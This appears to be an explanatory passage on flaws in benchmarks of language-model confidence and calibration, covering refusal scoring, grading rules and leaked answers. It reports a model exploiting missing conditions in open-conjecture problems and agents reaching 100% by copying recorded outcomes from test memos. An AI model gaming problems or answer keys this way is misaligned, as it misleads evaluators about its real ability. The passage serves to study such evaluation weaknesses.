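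ConfidenceBench scores a refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Refusing therefore improves a model's average if its answers score worse than 0.1875 on average, and worsens it if they score better. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models on questions about the exact wording of books, and most of those refusals were about copyright rather than uncertainty.

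In the study of open conjectures, the list left conditions out of two problems, and the model exploited these omissions to satisfy the problems as written. Khaitan and colleagues didn't count these as solutions. That decision raised the AUROC from 0.660 to 0.718 on the 92 problems that were still open when the model gave its probabilities, even though the probabilities didn't change.

For underspecified questions, Goloburda and colleagues had GPT-5 mark an answer as correct only if it asked for clarification. The models almost never did, so nearly all their answers to these questions counted as wrong, including any that correctly answered the most natural reading. An uncertainty score that only rose with a question's vagueness would do well under this rule.

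Test scores can be misleading if the model has access to the answer key, even when the key is correct. Dai and colleagues found that agents could reach 100% accuracy by looking up the recorded outcomes of the test memos. For example, if a healthcare company with a 12.3% chance of defaulting does default, an agent that copies this outcome is marked correct for predicting it. When graded against the exact probabilities instead, the same agents were less accurate than the best possible predictor.
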